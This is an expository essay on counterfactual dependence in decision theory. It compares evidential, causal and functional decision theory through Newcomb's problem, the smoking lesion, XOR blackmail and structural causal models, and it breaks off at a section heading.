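# Counterfactual dependence in decision theory: which inferences an agent's model of its choices must support

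## What a choice requires the agent to know

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. The usual advice is to take the option with the best expected results. To work those out, an agent needs both facts about the world as it stands and an account of which facts would differ, and how, under each option. This account is the agent's dependence model. Philosophers call the relation it describes counterfactual dependence. For example, the wetness of a road depends counterfactually on the rain if the road would have been dry had it not rained. Two agents who want the same things and agree about everything that has happened so far can still choose differently because their dependence models differ.

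### Options, outcomes and expected utility

The textbook picture of a decision contains options, states of the world and outcomes. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, explains it with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be bad. The options are to break it into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. The state is the sixth egg's condition, and each option together with a state gives an outcome, such as a six-egg omelette or five ruined eggs.

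Utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. To get an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Shaffer gives breaking the egg into the bowl a utility of 6 if the egg is good and 1 if it is bad. At even odds, the expected utility is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. On this theory, a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility.

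The egg is good or bad whatever the cook does, so the same probability applies to all three options. In many other decisions, the probabilities depend on the choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she had fun instead; failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. Not studying is better if she passes and also better if she fails, so she concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to use the same chance of passing for both options. If the chance is 90% with study and 20% without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6.

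So the formula needs a probability for each state on each option:

EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

Here A is an option, the S's are the possible states and U is utility. The main difficulty is how to interpret the word "if". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) writes three rival theories as one expected-utility formula in which only this term differs. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by expected utility conditional on taking them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by what they would bring about. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure and lets everything that depends on that output vary with it. The paper quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that such theories agree on how to value prospects but disagree about "the epistemic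 perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

### Supposition

To find the probability of a state if it takes an option, the agent supposes that it takes the option and works out what else would then be true. *Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, describes suppositions as propositions that people provisionally accept for the sake of argument, and includes forming plans among their uses. The agent has to make such a supposition for every option, including those it will reject. The model holds fixed the facts that come out the same whichever option the agent supposes it takes. The cook is right to hold the condition of the egg fixed, but the student is wrong to do the same with her chance of passing.

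The agent's need for this knowledge is easy to overlook because Savage defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state, which builds the link between act and outcome into the description of the act. Shaffer objects that this hides something the agent has to know. The list of acts and states alone doesn't rule out that cracking the egg would turn the others into gold, so the cook must also believe something like "if I were to break this egg into the bowl, and it is good, I would get a six-egg omelette". Shaffer also argues that nobody has a coherent way of assigning probabilities to such sentences, and concludes that both EDT and CDT rest on dubious foundations. One can doubt that conclusion and still accept the more modest point that a table of utilities and state probabilities leaves out something the agent has to know.

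### Three readings of "if I do A, then B"

The simplest reading of "if A, B" is the material conditional from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* defines it as false when A is true and B is false, and true in all other cases. A false antecedent (the part after "if") therefore makes the whole sentence true, whatever B is. The forum post *Decision theory* illustrates this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. On the material reading, it is true that the butter would have melted if it had been heated to 150°F, and also true that it would not have melted if it had been heated to 150°F.

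This means the material conditional cannot guide an agent's choice. Suppose the agent will in fact stay at home. Then "if I go out, I will be rich" and "if I go out, I will be ruined" are both true because the agent does not go out, and neither gives it a reason to stay or to go. The same problem arises in every choice, since at least one option is always left untaken. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) recounts the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that the material conditional captures the literal meaning of "if", and that our reluctance to assert conditionals with false antecedents comes from the conventions of conversation. Even if Grice is right about speech, his proposal does not help the agent decide which of the two true conditionals about going out to act on.

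Conditional probability does better than the material conditional. The probability of S given A is P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero. The agent discards every possibility in which A is false and rescales the rest. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, works through the sentence "If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot John F. Kennedy, somebody else did." A reader imagines learning that Oswald was not the gunman. This leaves only the worlds where the history books are wrong about him, to which the reader had given little probability. In those worlds Kennedy still died of a gunshot, so somebody else shot him. "Somebody else did" is therefore very probable and "nobody did" is very improbable, a distinction the material conditional cannot make.

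Conditional probability measures evidence, which can be irrelevant to a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rational agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. Conditional on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. That inference is sound, but it doesn't give her a good reason to take the $1, because taking it won't make such a stranger appear.

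The counterfactual reading concerns what would have happened. Yudkowsky evaluates "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" by a different procedure from the earlier sentence, though the two sound similar. He keeps the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes only that decision, and then runs events forward. In a causal model, setting a variable by hand in this way is called an intervention. Somebody who thinks Oswald acted alone should conclude that Kennedy would probably have survived. By the same procedure, the agent choosing between the two bills would be $99 poorer if she took the $1.

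Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the nearest possible world where its antecedent holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he suggested in a 1972 letter that the expected-utility formula use the probabilities of these conditionals, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion into a form of causal decision theory. Much still depends on which world counts as nearest. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with causal decision theorists that a choice should rest on counterfactuals, but disagree about which other facts should change in a counterfactual when the act changes.

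### Inference in both directions

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between inference and dependence with an example about earthquakes that set off burglar alarms. It appears in the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a forum post about an earlier theory of his. Somebody who feels the ground shake can infer that the alarm is ringing, and somebody who hears the alarm can infer, with less certainty, that the ground shook. But the dependence runs only one way, because shaking the house would set off the alarm, while pressing the alarm's test button would not shake the house.

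Classical logic does not capture the direction of dependence. "If there is an earthquake, the alarm rings" is logically equivalent to "if the alarm does not ring, there is no earthquake". A homeowner who used the second statement to choose an action would wrongly conclude that disabling the alarm prevents earthquakes.

Learning about one cause of an event can also change the probability of another. In *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Suppose the alarm is ringing and the radio then reports an earthquake. A burglary is now less likely because the earthquake could explain the alarm, but the earthquake did not prevent a burglary. An agent that treats every such inference as a fact about what its actions would change will often be wrong about their effects.

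### Newcomb's problem

Everybody agrees where the dependence lies in the alarm example, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem, the most famous problem in the field. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. The agent may take B alone or both boxes. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only B, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. The predictor left before the agent chooses.

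| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the agent lets the prediction vary with her choice. If she assumes that she takes one box, the chance that box B is full is 99%, and if she assumes that she takes two, it is 1%. Treating dollars as utility:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
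- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Now suppose that she holds the prediction fixed. Let p be her probability that box B is full. It is the same number whichever option she assumes:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for any value of p, so it doesn't matter how optimistic she is about what is in the box. The payoffs and the predictor's record are the same in both calculations, and the answer reverses only because the supposition has changed.

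Each side has an argument that its supporters find close to decisive. Those who take both boxes appeal to dominance, the principle that if one option is better in every state and the choice cannot affect the state, the agent should take it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever she sees, she would advise taking both, so the agent may as well do so without hearing from her. Those who take only the opaque box point to the predictor's record. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the predictor has played a thousand such games without an error, so everyone who took only the opaque box got a million and everyone who took both got a thousand. Defenders of taking both reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket is no way to get rich. On their view, the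 winners were lucky in what the predictor had put in the box.

I don't think either argument settles the matter, since each takes for granted the point in dispute.

People who already hold the contents of the box fixed find the friend's advice compelling, while those who already let the contents vary with the choice are persuaded by the record. Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

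### Two ways for a model to be wrong

A dependence model can be wrong in two ways. It can have a missed dependence, where it holds fixed a fact that varies with the choice, as when the student ignores the effect of studying on her exam. It can also have a spurious dependence, where it lets a fact vary with the choice although the choice makes no difference to it. An agent who took the $1 bill in the hope of a generous stranger would make this second error, as would someone who gave up smoking to avoid cancer in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both.

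In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers think that holding the prediction fixed misses a dependence, and two-boxers think that letting it vary with the choice adds a spurious one. Neither adding nor removing inferences is a safe default, because adding them makes a model less likely to miss dependences but more likely to include spurious ones, and removing them does the reverse.

The question of whether a good model must support all inferences from a choice can be read in two ways, and the answer may differ between them.

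One sense concerns how much the choice tells the agent about a single fact. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* quotes a reply in which Yudkowsky says when one computation, such as a predictor's, depends on another, such as the agent's reasoning. It does so if assuming various outputs of the agent's reasoning reveals something new about the predictor's output "in at least some cases". He also describes a "nice form", in which every possible output of the agent's reasoning settles the predictor's exact output. This is full dependence, and a perfect predictor would provide it. With a 99% predictor, dependence is only partial, because the choice tells the agent a lot about the prediction without settling it. Partial dependence can also be lopsided. If a predictor always recognises two-boxers but can only toss a coin about one-boxers, taking two boxes settles the prediction and taking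 one leaves it open. An agent who lets the prediction vary with the choice can still compare an expected $500,000 for one box with $1,000 for two. Yudkowsky suggests using probabilities for cases outside the nice form, as this comparison does.

The other sense concerns which inferences count. In this sense, a model supports all inferences if it treats everything that validly follows from the act as an effect of it, including conclusions about the act's causes and about other effects of those causes. The alarm example is a reason to reject such a model, and making the inferences more precise would not help. Suppose an alarm rings when there is an earthquake and at no other time, as long as nobody tampers with it. Its ringing would settle whether the ground shook, but disconnecting it still would not prevent earthquakes.

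Yudkowsky and Soares require an agent who imagines acting differently to imagine changes in "all and only" the things that depend on the output of her decision procedure. Her choice need not determine each of those things exactly, but she must not treat everything she can validly infer from her choice as an effect of it.

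## Counting every inference: conditional probability

Evidential decision theory uses conditional probability as its dependence model. Its standard form comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, as Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains. Each state gets the probability that it has given the act:

EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A and S₂) + …

An agent who follows this formula picks the act that she would be happiest to learn she had chosen.

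Nothing in the formula depends on why an act and a state go together. If studying helps students pass, P(pass | study) is high. If clever students both study more and pass more, P(pass | study) is also high, even if studying is useless. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, separate these inferences by splitting each state into a part C that the act can causally influence and a part K that it cannot:

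EU(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) × [Σ_C P(C | K and A) × U(K and C and A)]

The Σ signs mean that the agent sums over every possible K and every possible C. Causal decision theorists use the same formula as EDT, but with P(K) in place of P(K | A). An EDT agent therefore lets facts about the past, including those that caused her choice, vary with that choice whenever it is evidence about them.

Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they state its appeal fairly. Someone who wants to know how well she will do if she does A should look only at the possible worlds where she does A. In those worlds, the probability of K is P(K | A).

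### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT imagines a world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. (In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the common cause is a lesion in the arteries, hence the name.) Suppose that 20% of people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers and 10% of other people smoke. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use the same three rates for a different lesion, which makes people readier to fire a gun. Suppose also that 90% of carriers and 1% of other people get a fatal cancer. A population of 10,000 then looks like this:

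| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 1,600 | 1,440 | 400 | 360 |
| Others | 800 | 8 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Everyone | 2,400 | 1,448 (60.3%) | 7,600 | 432 (5.7%) |

Smokers are more than ten times as likely to get cancer as non-smokers. But among people who carry the gene, the rate is 90% whether or not they smoke, and among everyone else it is 1%. The rates in the bottom row differ only because two thirds of smokers carry the gene, compared with about one in nineteen non-smokers. If all 2,400 smokers quit smoking, 1,880 people would still get cancer.

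Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. An EDT agent who knows only the figures in the table calculates:

- Smoke: 0.397 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 ≈ $398,000
- Refrain: 0.943 × $1,000,000 ≈ $943,000

She refrains from smoking. But smoking would leave her $1,000 better off whether or not she carries the gene, so refraining costs her $1,000 and does not protect her. The philosopher David Lewis called this sort of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news". Her model contains a spurious dependence, because in it her genes vary with what she does this afternoon.

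### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that a self-aware EDT agent would smoke. His reply is called the tickle defense, after a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem. Imagine that the agent feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the opaque box is full. She then knows whether the box is full before she chooses, so her choice is no longer evidence about it. Real agents rarely get such tickles, but Eells thought that awareness of their own beliefs and desires could have the same effect.

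Khan sets out the argument in steps. Let C be the presence of the gene, A the act of smoking, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. In decision theory, beliefs and desires determine what an agent does, so the gene can affect her act only by affecting T. Once T is given, the gene makes no further difference:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions. If the gene tells us nothing more about the act, the act tells us nothing more about the gene:

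P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A)

Smoking is linked to cancer only through the gene, so it is no longer evidence of cancer either. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires has already taken T into account.

Suppose that the gene works by producing a craving. Eight in nine carriers feel it, as does one in nine non-carriers. Of those who feel it, 90% smoke, and nobody else does. This gives the same smoking rates as before. Somebody who notices the craving can infer that she has a two-thirds chance of carrying the gene and a 60.3% chance of cancer. She gets this bad news before she decides whether to smoke. Among people with the craving, smokers and non-smokers carry the gene equally often, so her risk is 60.3% whatever she does, and smoking is better by $1,000.

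The defence works when the common cause affects the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what these are. It fails if the gene also affects the act in some other way, for example by changing how people reason. Eells thought that an agent could ignore this possibility because her training and the rest of her make-up would influence her rationality far more than the gene would. His early version also assumed that a common cause accounts for the whole correlation between its effects. Eells and Sober later dropped this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

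Self-knowledge is the harder condition to meet. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formalisation of the smoking lesion, the agent must choose without knowing whether she likes smoking. They accept Eells's objection that this is contrived. They add that the statistics would mislead an agent who lived among other EDT agents, because none of them would smoke and there would be no correlation. They recommend abandoning the example. That seems right if the aim is to refute EDT, but the table still shows how conditioning makes a correlation due to a shared cause look like an effect of the choice.

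It is also unclear when the agent is supposed to learn T, since her beliefs and inclinations change as she thinks. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which an agent leans towards the better-looking act, treats her own leaning as evidence, and recalculates. Critics of the tickle defence have used such models against it. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that a better account of deliberation makes the defence work in Newcomb's problem. Khan extends Huttegger's model to a problem in which each option looks worse as the agent becomes more certain that she will take it. The result in that problem depends on further assumptions about how she deliberates.

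The defence that permits an evidentialist to smoke also commits her to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so she can no longer cite the million dollars as a reason to prefer her theory.

### XOR blackmail

Self-knowledge does not rescue EDT in a problem called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, who is always honest and in this version never mistaken, finds out whether the rumour is true. She then writes a letter asking for $1,000, and sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

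- The house is sound, and the owner will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the owner will not pay on receiving the letter.

Suppose the owner receives the letter, which explains the whole arrangement. She can infer that if she pays, the house is sound and she loses $1,000, and that if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays. Both inferences are valid, but whether the house had termites was settled before the predictor wrote the letter.

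The cost of paying becomes visible once the cases without a letter are included:

| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

As Soares and Levinstein point out, a willingness to pay only changes when the letter arrives. Suppose that each year the house has a 1% chance of termites and the predictor repeats her scheme. The expected yearly losses are:

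- Payer: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- Refuser: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The payer spends an average of $990 a year and has termites exactly as often as the refuser.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contains an earlier version with a much larger gap. An AI agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent sends a message on the same terms as the termite letter, but asks for $100 million. Before any message arrives, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million, while an agent that would refuse has an expected loss of $0.6 million.

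These figures assume that the predictor investigates every target and then follows her rule. Yudkowsky observes in *Termite dilemma* that a profit-seeking predictor would look for sound houses whose owners pay. He adds that owners who refuse hear from her only if they have termites, so the letter is a free warning.

An evidentialist can reply that, among owners who receive the letter, every payer loses $1,000 and every refuser loses $1,000,000. That is true because the predictor has selected payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. EDT also gives inconsistent recommendations here. If an EDT agent could commit to a policy before any letter arrived, she would choose to refuse, because refusing has an expected loss of $10,000 and paying has one of $10,990. She pays only because she calculates expected loss after conditioning on the letter.

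The tickle defence does not help because termites and a willingness to pay have no hidden common cause. They are unrelated across all houses and become related only among houses that receive a letter, just as a burglary and an earthquake become related once the alarm is ringing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge would still pay, but their conclusion relies on a predictor who foresees the act itself. If the predictor read only the owner's beliefs and desires, and the owner knew them equally well, the owner could work out what the predictor had expected. The owner could then infer from the letter, before deciding, whether the house had termites, and paying would provide no further evidence.

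Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case without a predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is 90% likely to be red after tails and 10% likely to be red after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later light is also red. They erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will choose the same way each time. John now sees red. If he does not pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he pays, he may be looking at a light he rigged himself, which is weaker evidence of tails. If John gives equal weight to each occasion on which he might be seeing red, the probability falls to about 87%. An EDT agent who fears torture enough will therefore pay, even though paying only makes any later light less informative.

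The argument depends on a disputed view of how people should reason when they do not know which round they are in, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument fails on a rival view. XOR blackmail does not have this weakness.

### Acts with probability zero

Conditioning on an act means dividing by its probability, so P(S | A) is undefined when P(A) is zero. In the smoking example, nobody without the craving smokes, so for someone who knows she lacks it, the probability of cancer given that she smokes is undefined.

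Soares and Fallenstein show that this is a general problem for deterministic agents. Given an accurate enough description of the agent and its surroundings, every act it will not take has probability zero. To choose well, the agent must compare those acts with the one it will take, but probabilities conditional on them are undefined.

In the version of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares formalise, the agent leaves out any act she is certain she will not take. Suppose that she can take $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take $1. She cannot evaluate taking $100, so she takes $1, and her certainty turns out to be correct. They credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with observing that extreme enough beliefs about her own choice can make an EDT agent do anything. Certainty that she will refuse would also stop her from paying the termite predictor, but somebody would first have to work out that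 refusing is right and then convince her that she will refuse.

The usual answer is that nobody should be completely certain of her own choice, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a new problem for this answer by supposing that an agent who learns that a ray has struck her must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she believes that she takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, she expects a net loss of $900 from taking it, so she prefers the $1. Every conditional probability now has a value, but the model includes a spurious dependence, because choosing the $100 doesn't attract cosmic rays.

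How worrying this is depends on how she came to be so sure of herself. Suppose that the chance of a ray is one in a million and that she gives herself just a 1% chance of choosing the $100 on purpose. A ray would then cause only about one in 10,000 of the cases where she takes the $100. The expected cost of the check-up would be about 10 cents, so she would take the money. She would refuse it only if she already thought a deliberate choice of $100 was almost as unlikely as a ray. Still, an agent's accurate beliefs about herself should not make a good dependence model fail.

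### The case for EDT

These examples can obscure EDT's practical advantages. Khan notes that EDT gives the same answer however the agent divides up the states, while many forms of CDT require states that do not depend on the act. An EDT agent would not make the exam student's mistake, and she does not have to decide first which facts her act can affect. She needs only her probabilities, not a separate theory of causes or counterfactuals.

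Arif Ahmed, EDT's most prominent recent defender, also disputes the charge that EDT tells people to bury their heads in the sand. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he thinks the charge fits only a theory that recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is not evidence that things are fine. This reply answers Lewis's wording better than it answers XOR blackmail, where the owner's beliefs are accurate and she still pays without gaining anything.

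Losing money is not peculiar to EDT, however. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe two scenarios in which a CDT agent voluntarily does so. Ahmed's own examples suggest that CDT's restrictions can throw away inferences that an agent needs. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses one in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either act places a bet on whether the past and the laws already guarantee that she keeps it down:

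| | They guarantee it | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keep arm down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Raising her arm pays more in both columns, so an agent who holds the past and the laws fixed will raise it. But if she raises it, the past and the laws cannot have guaranteed that she would keep it down, so she is certain to lose $1. If she keeps it down, she is certain to win $1. An EDT agent makes these inferences and keeps her arm down. Kment thinks Newcomb's problem counts against EDT, but he agrees with Ahmed that keeping her arm down is the right choice in this bet.

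## Counting only effects: causal models

Causal decision theorists want the agent to suppose that she takes an option and then change only what the option would influence. Some describe that influence with counterfactual sentences such as "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer". Others write an equation for how each fact comes about and override the equation for the act.

### Probabilities of counterfactuals

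Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start with a person who weighs a major decision by asking what would happen if she performed each act. Their formula multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of a whole counterfactual:

EU(A) = P(A □→ O₁) × U(O₁) + P(A □→ O₂) × U(O₂) + …

"A □→ O" means "if the agent were to do A, the outcome would be O".

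*Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (Dorst, 2013) goes through their treatment of Newcomb's problem. They call a state causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold after one act exactly when it would hold after the other. The million is already either in the opaque box or not, so "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" and "if I were to take both, the million would be there" are either both true or both false. The two counterfactuals therefore have the same probability, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

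The argument depends on how one reads the counterfactuals. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines somebody who took both boxes against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Many people can hear both of these sentences as true:

- If she had taken one box, the predictor would have expected that, and she would have got $1,000,000.
- If she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected two, and she would have got nothing.

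Philosophers call the million-dollar sentence a backtracking counterfactual because it goes from the act back to what must have preceded it. Causal decision theorists need the reading on which she gets nothing, which holds fixed everything except her choice and its effects.

Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's own formula favours taking one box. If the predictor is reliable, he says, it must be right in nearly all the possible worlds close to ours, so the nearest world where the agent takes one box is a world where the predictor expected her to. But this depends on what makes a world near. If the nearest world is the one with the same past up to the moment of choice, then for someone who in fact takes both boxes, the nearest world where she takes one is a world where the predictor makes a rare mistake. She can be sure that the predictor has foreseen her actual choice and also think that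 a different choice would have proved the predictor wrong. Dorst admits that his case rests on little more than intuition.

### Dependency hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper's formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. Gallow shows that the formula can misjudge an act when this assumption fails. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so that a buyer loses either $99 or $100. If nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. "If I were to buy the ticket, I would lose $99" is then false, and so is the same sentence with $100. An agent who believes this gives both sentences a probability of zero, so the formula gives buying the ticket an expected utility of zero, the same as declining it.

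David Lewis's version avoids this problem. It uses what he called dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does now. A hypothesis can give chances instead of definite outcomes. For the ticket, it gives a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100. With K for a dependency hypothesis, Lewis's formula is:

EU(A) = Σ_K P(K) × U(A and K)

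Here U(A and K) is the expected utility of doing A if K is true. For buying the ticket it is −$99.50.

The agent can be unsure which hypothesis is true. Suppose the student deciding whether to study for an exam suspects that studying is useless. Studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90% if it helps, and otherwise leaves it at 20%. With the payoffs from the earlier example, studying is worth 0.1 if it helps and −6.2 if it does not, while not studying is worth −0.6 in both cases. She should study only if she is more than about 89% sure that it helps. Lewis's formula uses the same P(K) for both acts. An EDT agent, however, would count it in favour of studying if the students who study were mostly those it helps.

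Other causal decision theorists build the hypotheses differently. Skyrms wanted to avoid unexplained counterfactuals, so his hypotheses describe the factors outside the agent's influence that bear on the outcome. James Joyce doubted that there is always even a definite chance of what would have happened. For example, if somebody had had one more child, there may be no definite chance that the child would have become a dentist. He and Jordan Howard Sobel start from each possible world and spread its probability over worlds where the agent does A, a procedure known as imaging. Gallow proves that all these versions agree when the counterfactual chances are definite and the agent has no evidence about the future that bypasses those chances.

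### Structural equations and interventions

None of these formulas tells the agent how to work out what depends on what. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, recommends structural equations, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed and that statisticians now use widely. The modeller writes an equation for each variable to show what determines it. For the smoking lesion, the equations are:

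- Gene := f₁(ε₁)
- Smoking := f₂(Gene, ε₂)
- Cancer := f₃(Gene, ε₃)
- Utility := f₄(Smoking, Cancer)

(Sjölander's own version also allows smoking to cause cancer.) The symbol := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. Each ε stands for everything else that influences its variable. These terms must be statistically independent of one another, so the modeller must add any other factor that influences both smoking and cancer as a separate variable.

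We can put the earlier rates into the equations by letting ε₂ and ε₃ be random whole numbers from 1 to 100. Carriers of the gene smoke if ε₂ is 80 or less, and other people smoke if it is 10 or less. Carriers get cancer if ε₃ is 90 or less, and other people get it only if ε₃ is 1. A carrier whose ε₂ is 50 and whose ε₃ is 30 therefore smokes and gets cancer. To find out what would have happened if she had refrained, we replace the equation for smoking with the value "no". We then recompute only the variables downstream of smoking, meaning those it influences directly or through other variables. Her gene and her random numbers stay the same, so she still gets cancer and only loses the $1,000 that smoking is worth to her.

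For somebody who doesn't know her gene or her numbers, the chance of cancer under either intervention is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 1% = 18.8%. This gives a different ranking from conditional probability:

| | Conditioning on the act | Intervening on the act |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer if she smokes | 60.3% | 18.8% |
| Chance of cancer if she refrains | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Expected utility of smoking | $398,000 | $813,000 |
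| Expected utility of refraining | $943,000 | $812,000 |

Smoking wins by exactly the pleasure it gives.

Yudkowsky accepts this ranking but rejects the 18.8% figure behind it. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* points out that someone who smokes does not have the average chance of cancer. In the example, 60.3% of smokers get it, more than three times the rate under the intervention. The ranking survives because the model uses the same figure for both options, so smoking would still win by $1,000 whatever that figure was. The figure would matter if she had already smoked and wanted to know whether a cancer scan was worth its price. She should then use 60.3%. A causal decision theorist can reply that 18.8% is the rate there would be if something made everybody smoke, not a forecast for people who choose to smoke.

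Yudkowsky thinks the same error becomes visible in Newcomb's problem. Suppose half of all players take one box, so the predictor fills the opaque box half the time. A CDT agent who uses this average expects $501,000 from taking both boxes, but players who take both average $11,000. This gap alone does not prove she chose wrongly, since the lesion calculation also gave a false forecast but the right act. Two-boxers think the two problems are alike. Yudkowsky thinks the graph for Newcomb's problem leaves out a common cause of the act and the prediction, namely the result of the agent's own reasoning.

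### When the graph is wrong

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. An agent with the wrong graph can carry out an intervention correctly and still choose badly.

Suppose the agent in the smoking lesion problem doesn't know about the gene. She sees that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, and explains this by drawing an arrow from smoking to cancer. Her graph has no arrow into smoking for an intervention to remove, so the cancer rates it gives under intervention are those observed among smokers and non-smokers. Because she left out the common cause, her model wrongly makes cancer depend on smoking, and she refrains from smoking and gives up the same $1,000 as an EDT agent.

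An agent whose causal graph leaves out an arrow can miss a dependence. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, discuss a doctor who can secretly give a patient a drug. Suppose the drug is a placebo, and 60% of patients recover if they know they are taking it, compared with 30% of those who get nothing. The doctor's graph has an arrow from taking the drug to recovery but none from the patient's beliefs to recovery. The doctor therefore expects 60% of secretly treated patients to recover, when only 30% will.

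A reversed arrow can produce both errors. If the homeowner in the alarm example drew the arrow from the alarm to the earthquake, the model would imply that disconnecting the alarm prevents earthquakes and that shaking the house does not set off the alarm.

Sometimes the right direction for a causal arrow depends on what the agent can do. Heckerman and Shachter describe an insulated gas cylinder with a movable top. Putting weights on the top sets the pressure, which determines the volume, while locking the top in place sets the volume, which determines the pressure. Nobody can do both at once, and a graph that suits one act would mislead someone considering the other.

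### Facts that do not respond to a decision

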